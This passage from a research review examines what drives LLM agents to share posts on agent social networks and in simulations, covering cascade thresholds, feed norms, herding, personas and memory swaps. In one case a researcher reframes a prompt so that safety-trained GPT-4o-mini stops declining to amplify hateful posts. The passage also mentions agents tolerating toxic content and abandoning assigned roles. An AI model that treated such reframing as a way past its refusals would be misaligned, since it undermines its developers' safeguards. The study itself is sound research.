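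Studies disagree on whether a post's emotional tone is related to the engagement it gets on Moltbook. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) reports that negative posts attract more comments. But *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found almost no correlation between sentiment and upvotes (r = 0.03) or comments (r = −0.01) in the scientific discussions it examined. Most of those texts were neutral, so there was little variation in which to detect an effect. Agents may prefer negative posts on some topics and not others.

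Tone can also affect the kind of reply a post receives. According to *MoltNet* (2026), hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, yet agents rarely escalated a dispute and tended to drop out instead. Controlled studies of emotion have measured choices other than sharing posts. For example, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that emotional context can alter a series of decisions by an agent.

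Votes on Moltbook did little to discourage harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the ten authors who had produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious items had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Downvotes made up 0.27% of their votes, about the same as across the site. Since agents rarely downvote anything, this is weak evidence that they approved of the content. Toxic replies mostly appeared under posts that weren't toxic, so a toxic post was not the usual trigger.

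Exposure may also partly explain all these Moltbook correlations. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), 85.9% of first contacts between two agents were comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes.

### Topic, length and the agent's own situation

In Jose and colleagues' data, political posts on Moltbook drew slightly more comments than other posts (7.6 against 7.1), and those comments were much more likely to be political (15% against 3%). On Chirper.ai, agents with clear political leanings sorted themselves by stance much less than people in a human network did (0.13 against 0.58 on the same scale as above). Neither result shows that agents prefer to share posts they agree with.

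Two Chirper.ai hashtags show why the effect of topic is hard to separate from other influences. #AIRights reached 1,833 agents, and #KillAllHumans reached 91. The agent that started #AIRights had 71 followers, while the one that started #KillAllHumans had nine. With one starting point for each hashtag, we can't tell whether #AIRights spread further because agents preferred a demand for rights to a call for violence or because it started with a larger audience.

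Evidence on length has the same weakness. Short automated messages may account for the length gap that Zerhoudi and colleagues found. They should be less of a problem in the scientific discussions, where length still had a weak positive correlation with upvotes and comments. Longer posts can also contain more facts, questions and arguments to respond to. A test of length alone would have to pad or trim a post without changing its substance.

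No one appears to have tested whether agents prefer to share content that concerns their own situation, such as news about their software or their tasks. In a sample of 300 Moltbook posts, *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) counted 103 about the agent's own work or job tasks. But agents may write about their work because it is already in their context, which makes it an easy subject, so the count is weak evidence of which posts by other agents they would share. Researchers could test this by showing agents two versions of the same security warning, one naming the agent's own harness and the other naming a different harness.

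### Whether agents share what people share

Research on people has gone further. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Berger and Milkman analysed nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles and found that those evoking high-arousal emotions, such as awe, anger or anxiety, were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad articles were less likely to. In their experiments, people were also more willing to share the more arousing version of a story. Brady and colleagues (2017) found that, in more than 500,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, each additional word with both moral and emotional content was associated with about 20% more retweets. According to research cited by Bouleimen and colleagues, people are also more likely to share statements they have seen before, partly because those statements seem more accurate.

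Agents share some of people's preferences, as one might expect of models that learn from human writing, but not all of them. Jose and colleagues point out that propaganda also draws more comments from people on Reddit. But human judges mostly rejected the product descriptions that the models favoured, and the four models in the repetition experiment each responded differently, with only one closely resembling the human pattern. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared people and agents directly. In the study, 391 people gave their opinion on a topic, read three messages from peers and gave their opinion again. The researchers matched each person with an agent that received the same messages and a profile of that person, and the agents struggled to reproduce how people's opinions changed.

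Later training is one reason why human preferences may not carry over to agents. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to continue text, favoured their own group and disparaged others, as people tend to. Only some of the models with further training did so. Another reason is that human text contains what people wrote and reposted, but seldom what they saw and chose not to share, so a model has few examples of that choice.

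## How do visible shares and crowded feeds change the decision?

A feed usually shows an agent how others have responded to a post and places that post among others that compete for a response. Both can change the agent's decision even if the post stays the same. Baumann and Starnini measured how an agent's answer depends on the number of followed accounts that have already shared a post. Peng and colleagues varied the size of the feed and recorded how responses correlated with like and reshare counts.

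### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

Baumann and Starnini estimated f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it. Their prompt contained the post, an instruction to maximise engagement, and a statement that m of the k peers the agent followed supported the post. They collected 200 answers per estimate, so the standard error was at most 3.5 percentage points. They used mistral:7b, a small open-weight model, and covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries for each of four political posts.

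The model's probability of sharing a post depends on more than the fraction of contacts who have shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the probability was at most 0.01 for every post. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

In this model, both the fraction and the number of sharers needed to make an agent likely to share depend on how many contacts it has. An agent with 20 contacts becomes more likely than not to share once 28% to 34% of them have, or about six or seven accounts. With 152 contacts, the fraction falls to between 8% and 12%, but the number rises to between 12 and 18 accounts. Classic theories of cascades assume instead that people respond to a fixed fraction or a fixed number of sharers. The evidence on people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite one study in which the fraction that Skype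 users needed did not appear to depend on how many contacts they had, and others in which well-connected Twitter users were less likely to share any given message.

A post's content matters most when an agent has few contacts. The table gives the probability that an agent shares a post when one of its two or three contacts has shared it.

| Post | One of two has shared | One of three has shared |
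|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 |

It is unclear why the gun-rights post stands out. According to *Herd Behavior* (2025), a study of peer influence among agents, whether an agent conforms depends mainly on how confident it is in its own answer compared with how confident its peers seem. If sharing works the same way, the model may have needed less support from its peers to share this post than the others. Baumann and Starnini did not measure the model's confidence or test other wordings of the post, so the difference could also come from a phrase such as "the right to".

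### From one agent's answers to a cascade

The researchers placed 1,000 agents on a network to see how these answers affect a population, and made a few of them, called seeds, share the post at the start. In each round, every agent with a newly sharing contact received the prompt with its current m and k. An agent that declined was asked again when more of its contacts shared, without a record of its earlier answer. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

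The measured probabilities can predict the outcome without running the model again. The first step is to account for repeated chances. An agent with m sharing contacts has had one chance to share at each count from 1 to m, so the probability that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, an agent with three contacts shares the milder migration post with probability 0.20 when the first contact has shared it. If the probability were 0.50 once the second contact had shared it (a figure chosen for illustration), the agent would have shared by then with probability 1 − 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60.

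The next step is to find s, the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that ends up sharing. Suppose the link leads to an agent with k contacts. Leaving out the contact at the near end of the link, the agent has k − 1 others, and each of them shares with probability s. The binomial formula then gives the probability that exactly m of them share, and F(m, k) gives the probability that the agent shares as a result. Averaging over m gives A(k, s), the overall probability that such an agent shares. With ρ for the fraction of seeds and w(k) for the fraction of links that lead to an agent with k contacts, s must satisfy

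s = ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σ w(k) A(k, s)

The sum runs over all values of k. The unknown s appears on both sides because whether an agent shares depends on its contacts, which depend on their own contacts. The researchers start with s = 0, calculate the right-hand side, substitute the result for s and repeat until the value stops changing. This follows the cascade outwards from the seeds to the first point where it would stop. A similar average over all k contacts of each agent then gives the final number of sharers.

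Baumann and Starnini tested the method on three kinds of network: a sparse random network with an average of two contacts per agent, a denser one with five, and a network with hubs, where most agents have three to five contacts but a few have far more. They ran 100 cascades with the real model for each combination of post, network and seed size. The predictions closely matched these cascades, although the post about the police and, to a lesser extent, the milder migration post spread slightly earlier than predicted.

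The close match is not very surprising, because each agent in the simulation received exactly the prompt used in the measurement and had no memory, so the measured probabilities described it completely. The result confirms that the theory works on these networks, but it doesn't show that cascades would be equally predictable among agents that remember earlier posts or read the comments on them.

The theory also gives the smallest fraction of seeds from which a post reaches half the population.

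| Post | Sparse random network | Denser random network | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun rights | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Defunding the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Limiting migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stopping migration | Not reached with 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

For three of the posts, more links between agents make it easier to reach half the population. The gun-rights post spreads best on the sparse network, where starting with 16 of the 1,000 agents is enough to reach about 73% of the population.

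### When can a small seed spread?

A condition that the sociologist Duncan Watts published in 2002 explains the exception. At the start of a cascade, hardly any agent has two sharing contacts, so growth depends on agents that share after seeing a single one. Suppose an agent with k contacts has just seen its first contact share. It shares with probability f(1, k), and if it does, it exposes its k − 1 other contacts. The average number of further sharers that each new sharer produces is therefore

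Σ w(k) × (k − 1) × f(1, k)

This is the reproduction number for the early stage of a cascade on a network. If it is above 1, even a tiny seed can spread through much of the population.

On the sparse network, an agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has two other contacts on average. Because f(1, k) depends on k, the calculation has to use the right value for each number of contacts. Simply doubling the 0.82 measured for the gun-rights post with three contacts would give 1.64, well above the threshold, but it would apply the three-contact value to every agent. The fractions of links in the table come from the standard formula for a random network with an average of two contacts.

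| Contacts, k | Fraction of links, w(k) | Other contacts, k − 1 | f(1, k) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0 | Not needed | 0 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 4 or more | 0.323 | 3.7 on average | About 0.06 on average | 0.08 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.79 |

Baumann and Starnini report a total of 0.79 for the gun-rights post. Agents with two or three contacts contribute all but 0.08 of it, which implies that f(1, k) averages about 0.06 for agents with four or more. A single sharer nearly always persuades an agent with two or three contacts to share the post, but almost never persuades one with more. For the other three posts, the total is between 0.03 and 0.33.

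At 0.79, the post stays below the threshold, and a chain that begins with one new sharer reaches an average of about five agents (1/(1 − 0.79)) before it dies out. Sixteen seeds start many such chains at once. Where two chains meet, some agents see a second sharer and decide again, which the condition does not account for. Because the total is already so close to 1, a few of these repeat decisions can make up the difference, which is why such a small seed was enough.

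### Why an average response gives the wrong answer

Baumann and Starnini tried using one response curve for every agent, which could avoid most of the two million queries. They averaged their curves over all the numbers of contacts that occurred in a network, and the predictions were wrong by amounts that depended on the post.

For most combinations of post and network, the average predicted too much spread. In the network with hubs, only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but they accounted for 94% of the different values of k and so dominated the average. These agents need a smaller fraction of their contacts to share, so the average overstated how easily the other agents could be persuaded. For the gun-rights post on the sparse network, the average predicted too little spread. It gave a probability of 0.45 when a third of contacts had shared, but the measured probability was 0.82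 when one of three had, so it failed to predict the cascade.

A curve measured in one large group did even worse. The researchers applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. Every post took over every network from a seed of 0.5% when they matched agents by the fraction of sharers, but no post spread much beyond its seeds when they matched by the number. A test in a group chat of 155 agents could therefore badly mislead a developer whose agents mostly follow four or five accounts.

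### What the instruction to maximise engagement may have done

The numbers come from one small model and one prompt, and the prompt gave the model a reason to follow the crowd. If a user wants engagement, support from other accounts is evidence that a post will attract it. Sharing may therefore rise with m because the model is sensibly pursuing the stated goal, rather than because it has a general tendency to copy. Baumann and Starnini included the instruction to give agents a reason to share, and did not run the test without it. A neutral instruction could lower the probabilities, flatten the curves, or both.

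The question treated supporting a post and resharing it as the same thing. The researchers asked the model whether it supported the post "to reshare it", and described contacts who had shared it as supporters. An agent that would share a post to criticise it had no clear way to answer. When the model declined to take a position, the researchers repeated the query, and after five such replies in a row they chose YES or NO at random. Frequent refusals would have moved the measured probability towards 0.5.

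These choices affect the exact probabilities more than the main finding. The prompt was identical apart from the post, m and k, so the wording can't explain why 2 of 10 and 20 of 100 led to different answers. Another model could still respond to the same numbers differently.

### Crowded feeds and stated norms

In the Weibo-like simulation by Peng and colleagues, posts competed with one another in feeds of about 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts. Three always came from accounts the agent followed, and the recommendation system supplied the rest. The agents all ran on Qwen-8B, and their profiles and follow links came from real users. Each run simulated one day and started with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek.

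The researchers combined each feed size with three versions of the system prompt, making twelve conditions. The first version gave no information about what users typically do. The second described liking as typical, with approximate shares of 80% likes, 15% reposts and 5% quotes. The third described reposting as typical, with 90% reposts and 10% quotes, and gave no figure for likes. Psychologists call a statement about what others commonly do a descriptive norm.

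Agents mostly just read. The table shows how often they did something else, as a range across the four feed sizes.

| Stated norm | Likes | Quotes | Reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1–9.5% | 0.7–4.2% | Below 0.2% |
| Liking is typical | 14.5–24.8% | 0.5–2.0% | Below 0.2% |
| Reposting is typical | 0.1–2.9% | 0.3–1.1% | 1.6–5.5% |

Describing reposting as typical in the prompt made reposts at least eight times as common. The researchers set this norm themselves and kept the starting posts, network and ranking rules the same, so this is good evidence that the prompt caused the change. Part of the increase replaced likes, which nearly disappeared, and quotes, which became less common.

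Agents' responses did not match the percentages in the prompt. When the prompt put reposts at 15%, they made up less than 1% of responses. When it put them at 90%, their predicted share was 62% in the smallest feed and 83% in the largest. Peng and colleagues take this variation as a sign that agents used the norm as information about their surroundings and were not just obeying an order. But a small model that follows orders imperfectly could produce the same pattern. The researchers also suggest that a preference for longer outputs may have led the model to favour quotes over plain reposts, since quotes require added text.

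Larger feeds made a response to any given post less likely. When no norm was stated and a post had a popularity score of zero, the odds of a response were 35% lower in a feed of 10 than in a feed of 7, 53% lower in a feed of 18 and 73% lower in a feed of 33. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) The probability of a response fell from about 5.8% in the smallest feed to 1.7% in the largest.

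An agent with a crowded feed may still respond just as much overall. If the model could respond to each post separately, seven posts at 5.8% would produce about 0.4 responses per visit, and 33 posts at 1.7% would produce about 0.6. But each time the agent saw a particular post, it would still be less than a third as likely to respond to it as in the smaller feed.

People respond less in crowded feeds partly because their attention is limited, but agents may respond less for a different reason. When the feed grew from 7 posts to 33, the proportion from followed accounts dropped from 43% to 9%, and the recommendation system filled the extra space with lower-ranked posts. Agents may have ignored the additional posts because they were less relevant. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a design that could help separate such explanations.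 It changes the volume, position and source of news posts in three separate interventions and checks the effects against a field experiment with people.

### Why an odds ratio of 102 does not measure the effect of popularity

In the study by Peng and colleagues, agents were more likely to respond to posts that showed more likes and reshares. Each post's popularity score was the logarithm of those counts. A one-unit increase in the score made the odds of a response about 102 times as high, but only in the smallest feed with no stated norm, where it raised the predicted probability from 5.8% to about 86%.

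The experiment doesn't establish that showing a higher count has this effect, because the researchers set the feed size and the norm, while the counts arose from what agents did during the simulation. A post that appealed to Qwen-8B collected likes early, and it also appealed to later agents because they ran on the same model. Those agents would have been more likely to respond even if the count had been hidden.

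Suppose, for example, that agents ignore like counts completely and have a 20% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of liking post B. After 100 views each, A has about 20 likes and B has about two. The next agent has the same chances of liking each post, so its odds of liking the more popular one are about 12 times its odds of liking the other, even though the counts had no effect on its choice.

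The regression has no terms for individual posts, agents or times of day that could remove such differences, only the popularity score, the feed size, the norm and their combinations. Using the same coefficients, the ratio in the largest feed is about 45 with no stated norm and about 2,950 when the prompt describes reposting as typical. Peng and colleagues interpret the second pattern as greater responsiveness to popularity in crowded feeds. That is possible, because an agent with 33 posts to choose from could use the counts to decide which to repost. But each condition also produced its own counts. Under the reposting norm, agents responded to very few posts, and the model may have chosen those posts anyway.

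To measure the effect of the count, researchers would have to show agents the same post with randomly assigned counts and keep other social influences constant. *OASIS* (2024), which introduced the simulator that Peng and colleagues built on, shows one way to control those influences. In one of its experiments, a single controlled account wrote all the posts and agents could not follow anyone, so a relationship with the author could not affect their votes.

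*Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which the researchers hid social statistics from simulated users. Reposts and follows rose modestly. This is consistent with visible popularity encouraging sharing, because most posts and accounts on a network have low counts, which can discourage agents from sharing or following them. In their explanations, the agents often treated follower counts as a measure of influence. Baumann and Starnini's results are compatible with this discouraging effect, since their agents almost never shared a post that only a small fraction of their contacts had shared. Visible counts may therefore reduce total sharing while concentrating it on a few posts.

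### Do agents need less social proof than people?

*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people who had answered the same questions. In one experiment, 277 people chose between carbon-capture policies, and in the other, 284 chose between messaging apps. Each question offered three options and the choice of none, and showed what percentage of the person's friends already supported or used each option, from 1% to 98%. The researchers then gave the questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a prompt describing one participant's age, education, income and other characteristics.

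From the choices they estimated an adoption threshold, the smallest percentage of adopting friends at which a person or agent would adopt too. The formula is

τ = (U₀ − U_A) / γ

where U₀ is the value of changing nothing, U_A is the value of the option's own features, and γ is the value of each additional percentage point of friends. If changing nothing is worth three units more than the features of an app, and each percentage point of friends adds 0.05 units, the threshold is 60%. If each point adds 0.1, it is 30%.

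Agents tended to have lower thresholds than people in both experiments. The difference in how agents and people weighed their friends' choices was clearest for the policies. The percentage of friends accounted for 51.4% of the total feature importance for GPT-3.5 and 32.4% for Gemini, against 12.8% for people. These figures are relative, so the agents' figures could be higher because agents cared more about friends or less about everything else. One possible reason for the low thresholds, which Hitz and colleagues recognise, is that an agent won't pay a policy's monthly cost or have to learn a new app.

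The researchers used these thresholds in simulations on 18 friendship networks from American schools. In one setup, GPT agents replaced 20% of the people, and a randomly chosen 1% of the population adopted the policy or app at the start. Policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in a network of people only, and messaging apps reached 2.22 times as many users.

The simulations assume that an agent adopts once the fraction of adopting contacts reaches its threshold, regardless of how many contacts it has, an assumption that failed for mistral:7b. The prompts gave percentages, not the number of friends, so the experiment couldn't test whether 45% of five friends has the same effect as 45% of a hundred. The simulated increases are therefore less certain than the lower thresholds. The agents also chose products and policies rather than posts, and an agent that adopts something easily may not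 be as quick to share it.

### Small models may follow the crowd more than large ones

The agents in these experiments ran on models that are small or several years old. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers showed agents what others currently recommended and measured how far the agents' choices then differed from choices made independently. Every model they tested followed the crowd to some degree. Their human benchmark was Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download after seeing how often others had downloaded them.

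When the influence was strong, GPT-5 came close to human divergence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Of the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, all but GPT-5 nano diverged less than every model without this step. The tasks differed from those in Music Lab, so the comparison with people is only approximate. But mistral:7b and Qwen-8B are much closer in size to Gemma than to a frontier model, so they may be unusually sensitive to what others do. Larger models might need more sharers before they join in, which would raise the seed sizes at which cascades take over.

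How the prompt presents other agents' choices may matter as much as which model is used. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which a model answered multiple-choice questions after reading how many other agents had picked each option. When the researchers replaced these totals with a round-table discussion between agents, the tendency to follow the majority shrank considerably and, in some set-ups, vanished. They argue that advanced models recognise the original format as a psychology experiment and answer accordingly.

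Baumann and Starnini's prompt has the same format and simply states that m of k peers support a post. This is less of a problem for sharing on social media than for group discussion, because real feeds display counts. But the prompt gave agents only one fact besides the count, and real feeds rarely show so little. The discussion also gave agents one another's arguments, so the weaker conformity may have come from having better reasons to disagree rather than from the absence of a stated total.

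## How much depends on instructions, persona and memory?

Researchers who study what makes agents share have to write prompts for them, and the prompts may determine the result. If a prompt says that hostile users share hostile posts, and the simulated hostile users then do so, the experiment is mainly evidence that the model follows instructions.

### A prompt that states sharing rates

In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, Huang (2026) collected three widely reposted hateful posts from the social network Bluesky, which targeted trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes. A popular entertainment post served as a harmless control. The accounts that had reposted each post became the agents in a simulation. For each agent, GPT-4o-mini received the post, the number of followed accounts that had already shared it, and a profile giving the account's community, type, stance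 on the topic and past engagement with toxic content. The model returned a probability of resharing, which the program used to decide at random whether the agent reshared the post.

The system prompt contained these guidelines:

| User and post | Stated probability of resharing |
|---|---|
| Hostile user with medium or high engagement with toxic content, inflammatory post | 0.7–0.95 |
| Sympathetic user, hateful post shared to oppose it | 0.2–0.5 |
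| Uncontroversial post that matches the user's interests | 0.5–0.8 |

The prompt also stated that users are more likely to reshare content when others in their community have reshared it, and when more of the accounts they follow have done so. It instructed the model to rely strictly on these patterns and the user's profile.

The simulation assumes that hostile users share hateful posts more readily than sympathetic users and that visible sharing by others encourages more of it, so it can't test either claim. Hostile users made up 98% to 100% of the simulated resharers of the hateful posts, close to the real 97.4% to 99.7%. But a random choice of agents would also have come close, because the agents were the real reposters and nearly all of them were hostile. A baseline that gave every agent the same probability and ignored the post had a slightly smaller average error (0.67 percentage points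 against 1.00). Huang also takes the absence of hostile resharers in the control as evidence that the model responds to content, but the control post had no target group, and none of its real reposters had a hostile label either.

The simulation can still test consequences that the prompt doesn't state, such as the shape of a cascade. On that measure, the full simulation had a smaller error than the fixed-probability baseline (0.73 against 1.06), but a version without individual profiles had an even smaller error (0.57).

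Huang added platform notices to the posts, in five wordings and three positions. The cascade of the anti-trans post grew by 29% to 48% in all 15 combinations, the anti-diversity cascade grew by up to 5%, and the anti-Muslim one barely changed. Huang compares this with the implied-truth effect, but in that effect warnings on some posts make people trust the posts without warnings, whereas here the labelled post itself spread further. Another possible explanation is that a notice saying a post may be hateful could lead the model to class it as inflammatory, and so apply the highest rates stated in the prompt to hostile users. Rerunning the test without those rates would show whether this is the reason.

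An earlier version of the prompt, used in a pilot, produced almost the opposite behaviour. Huang told the model that it was a user with a given profile and asked whether it would reshare. The model amplified hateful content 0% to 5% of the time and harmless content 92% of the time. Huang attributes this to safety training and changed the task to predicting what someone else would do. The final prompt may be better for simulating people, but the pilot prompt is closer to the situation of an agent deciding for itself what to share.

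Huang's findings about the real cascades are separate from the simulation, and most did not hold in further cases. In all three original hateful cascades, at least 90% of reposters were hostile, most reposts came directly from the original post, and reposts crossed community lines slightly more often than follower links did. None of these three patterns held in any of three further hateful cascades. In two of the original cascades and one of the new ones, reposts connected users who engaged similarly with toxic content more often than follower links did.

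Huang's explanation is that the original posts used coded language, while the later ones were explicit enough to provoke opposition. In one of the explicit cascades, 54.8% of reposters supported trans people and only 0.9% were hostile. The explanation is plausible, but the three successful cascades are the ones the findings came from, so confirming the pattern would require new cascades of coded hate speech.

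### Taking an instruction out

*The PIMMUR Principles* offers a test for such instructions. The name stands for six requirements: agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, keep memories, act under minimal control and be unaware of the experiment's purpose, and researchers should compare the results with real data on people. An instruction violates minimal control if the simulation could run without it but the reported result would probably disappear. Huang's simulation could run without the stated rates, but nobody has checked which of its results would remain.

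Six language models checked 576 published simulations against the six requirements. Among those with enough information to judge, 46.7% met the requirement of minimal control. For studies of information diffusion and misinformation, the figure was 34.6%. These percentages are approximate because the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers (average kappa of 0.49).

The same researchers also repeated some earlier experiments with the questionable instruction removed. One simulated the spread of fake news among 30 agents, which were originally told to show confirmation bias by favouring information that fitted their existing beliefs. An average of 56.1% of agents believed the fake news at the end with this instruction and 32.8% without it, a difference of 23.3 percentage points (95% interval 11.5 to 35.1). The instruction therefore accounted for much of the apparent spread of belief.

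Another experiment was a telephone game, in which each agent retells a message to the next. The researchers used 20 texts and chains of 15 agents, and ran each text five times under each of three conditions. They told agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible" in the original prompt, omitted this instruction in the second condition, and told agents to be as inaccurate as possible in the third. A language model scored how close each retelling was in meaning to the original text.

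Messages lost their original meaning faster without the accuracy instruction, so the instruction had been limiting distortion. The reported coefficient is 0.011. If this is the extra loss per retelling, as the analysis implies, it adds up to 0.165 over 15 retellings, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Chains without the instruction and chains told to be inaccurate did not differ statistically significantly (P = 0.079), but a real difference could have gone undetected. Even in the chains without the instruction, the prompt still asked the agent to relay a message. All the chains ran on an early-2024 version of GPT-3.5, and newer models may retell more faithfully or respond differently to the instruction.

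Removing an instruction is right when a study makes claims about people, and the six principles are mainly meant for such studies. When the subject is deployed agents, their instructions are part of what is being studied. In Peng and colleagues' simulation, for example, a stated norm made reposts more common. An owner could write the same sentence into an agent's persona file, and its effect on sharing would then be real.

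### Identity is not a sharing habit

Many simulations give each agent a biography, on the assumption that agents with different biographies will behave differently. In *From Who They Are to How They Act*, La Gatta, Orlando and colleagues (2026) tested whether biographies alone are enough to produce these differences. In their simulation, 980 agents made 25 decisions each. For each decision, an agent received a set of recommended posts and could write a post, reshare, like, dislike, comment, follow someone or do nothing.

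In one version, agents had only an identity profile with their background, interests and social role. In the full version, each agent also had one of seven behavioural traits describing how it tended to use the platform. For example, a Content Amplifier often reshares but rarely writes posts, while a Silent Observer rarely does anything. The table shows the average proportion of each type of action for agents running on Llama 3 70B.

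| Action | Identity only | Identity and behavioural trait |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a post | 83.7% | 25.3% |
| Resharing | 0.004% | 19.2% |
| Liking, disliking or commenting | 16.3% | 25.5% |
| Doing nothing | 0.006% | 30.0% |

With 24,500 decisions in total, 0.004% amounts to a single reshare.

The agents largely did what their traits described. Content Amplifiers reshared in 77.0% of their decisions and Balanced Participants in 46.6%, while Proactive Contributors wrote posts almost every time. The overall reshare rate of 19.2% reflects a population with equal numbers of each trait, and would have been higher with more amplifiers. The traits may not explain the whole difference between the full version and the identity-only version. The full version also gave agents a record of how long ago they had last performed each type of action, including any they had never tried. The identity-only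 version lacked this record because it follows the original software. Agents may be more likely to reshare after reading that they never have.

Personality descriptions did not have the same effect as behavioural traits. La Gatta and colleagues gave other agents high or low levels of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Resharing stayed close to zero whichever trait an agent had. Some descriptions, such as low extraversion, made agents less active, but active agents still mostly wrote their own posts.

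This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' study of conflict news, in which the assigned personality largely determined whether an agent rarely or usually shared. The options given to the agents may explain the difference. Tian and colleagues' agents could only share a report or decline, while agents in the other simulation could also write a post, which they chose far more often than resharing. A personality could make an agent more willing to share when asked without making it choose resharing over writing a post. The studies also used different models and content, so only an experiment that gives the same agents both sets of options could confirm this.

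Once agents had behavioural traits, the simulation could test how the choice of recommended posts affects spread, which the traits did not specify. When the system recommended posts on topics close to the agent's own, 64.8% of reshared posts went no further than one reshare, compared with 52.0% when recommendations were random. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that random recommendations carried posts beyond the group already interested in the topic. The traits were the same in both conditions, so the recommendations are a more likely cause of the difference than the instructions.

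The comparison with real users is less informative because the researchers assigned traits to 1,001 simulated Twitter users according to how often the real users posted, reshared, interacted or stayed inactive. Users with the amplifier trait reshared most in both the real and simulated networks, which shows that the traits can reproduce a known pattern of activity.

### When a conversation overrides the role

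A persona stays in the prompt while the text around it grows, and much of that text may come from another agent. *Echoing* (2025), which covers more than 2,500 conversations between agents in 66 configurations, describes a failure in which an agent abandons its assigned role and begins to mirror its partner. For example, an agent told to bargain as a buyer might start to argue like the seller.

The study examined roles in conversation and did not measure resharing. But if an agent's reluctance to share depends on its persona, a long exchange with an eager sharer could weaken that reluctance. A sharing probability measured at the start of a conversation may therefore not apply after many messages.

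### Giving one agent another's memory

An agent's own notes and past conversations can also compete with its persona. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated social world of 50 agents running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona, wrote its own memory and had no assigned task. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or use group workspaces.

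The researchers ran this world ten times with the same personas and empty memories. In at least four runs, 23 pairs of agents developed lasting contact, against about 12 expected from the number of partners each agent had. Personas therefore had some influence on who kept in touch with whom. But 370 pairs developed lasting contact in only one run, so much also depended on how each run unfolded. The same personas running on Llama 4 Scout showed no such excess of recurring pairs.

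Comparing agents within a run cannot separate the effects of persona and memory, because the persona influences both what an agent does and what it writes in its memory. If a sociable agent with notes about many friends sends a lot of messages, either the persona or the notes could be the reason. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers can save the state of the simulated world at one moment and restart from it twice, once unchanged and once with the agent's memory replaced by another's. Persona, model and follow links stay the same, so a difference larger than the normal variation between runs must come from the swap.

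Alisch and colleagues first swapped only the memory files between 20 ordinary agents and one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave the agents 40 tasks outside the running world and measured how far each agent's responses were from those of the average ordinary agent.

| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
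| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory moved its responses 59% of the way toward the authoritarian agent's. Giving it the authoritarian persona but keeping its ordinary memory moved them 53% of the way. Memory alone can therefore change an agent's responses about as much as persona can, at least with this unusual agent as the source.

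The researchers then restarted the live world for 24 hours after swapping both memory and conversation history between agents, while keeping their personas in place. In one pair, the authoritarian agent had already fallen silent before the swap. The ordinary agent that received its memory and history took no action on any platform, compared with 49 actions in the control run. The swap had only a small effect on the authoritarian agent, which took four actions with the ordinary agent's memory and history and none with its own.

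The other pair was two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. With Leonard's memory and history, Jacquelynn's account sent 1,148 messages to other agents, compared with 53 in its control run. Leonard's former regular partners received 37% of the 1,148 messages. Jacquelynn's former partner, who had received all 53 in the control run, received 10%.

After receiving Jacquelynn's state, Leonard's account sent 272 messages, all to Leonard's old partner Mary. The account still followed Mary, so the agent kept seeing her posts and answered them. It replied in private messages, as Jacquelynn would have, whereas Leonard had used public posts. The transferred state changed how the agent responded, but the account's follow links still determined whose posts it saw.

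Alisch and colleagues averaged the results for all four accounts that had received another agent's state. They also swapped the personas of Leonard and Jacquelynn while leaving their states in place. On the scale below, 0 means an account behaved as it did in its own control run, and 1 means it behaved as the donor did in the donor's control run.

| Behaviour | Memory and history swapped | Persona swapped |
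|---|---|---|
| Choice between private messages and posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the agent's reasoning | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Amount of reading | 0.9 | 1.0 |

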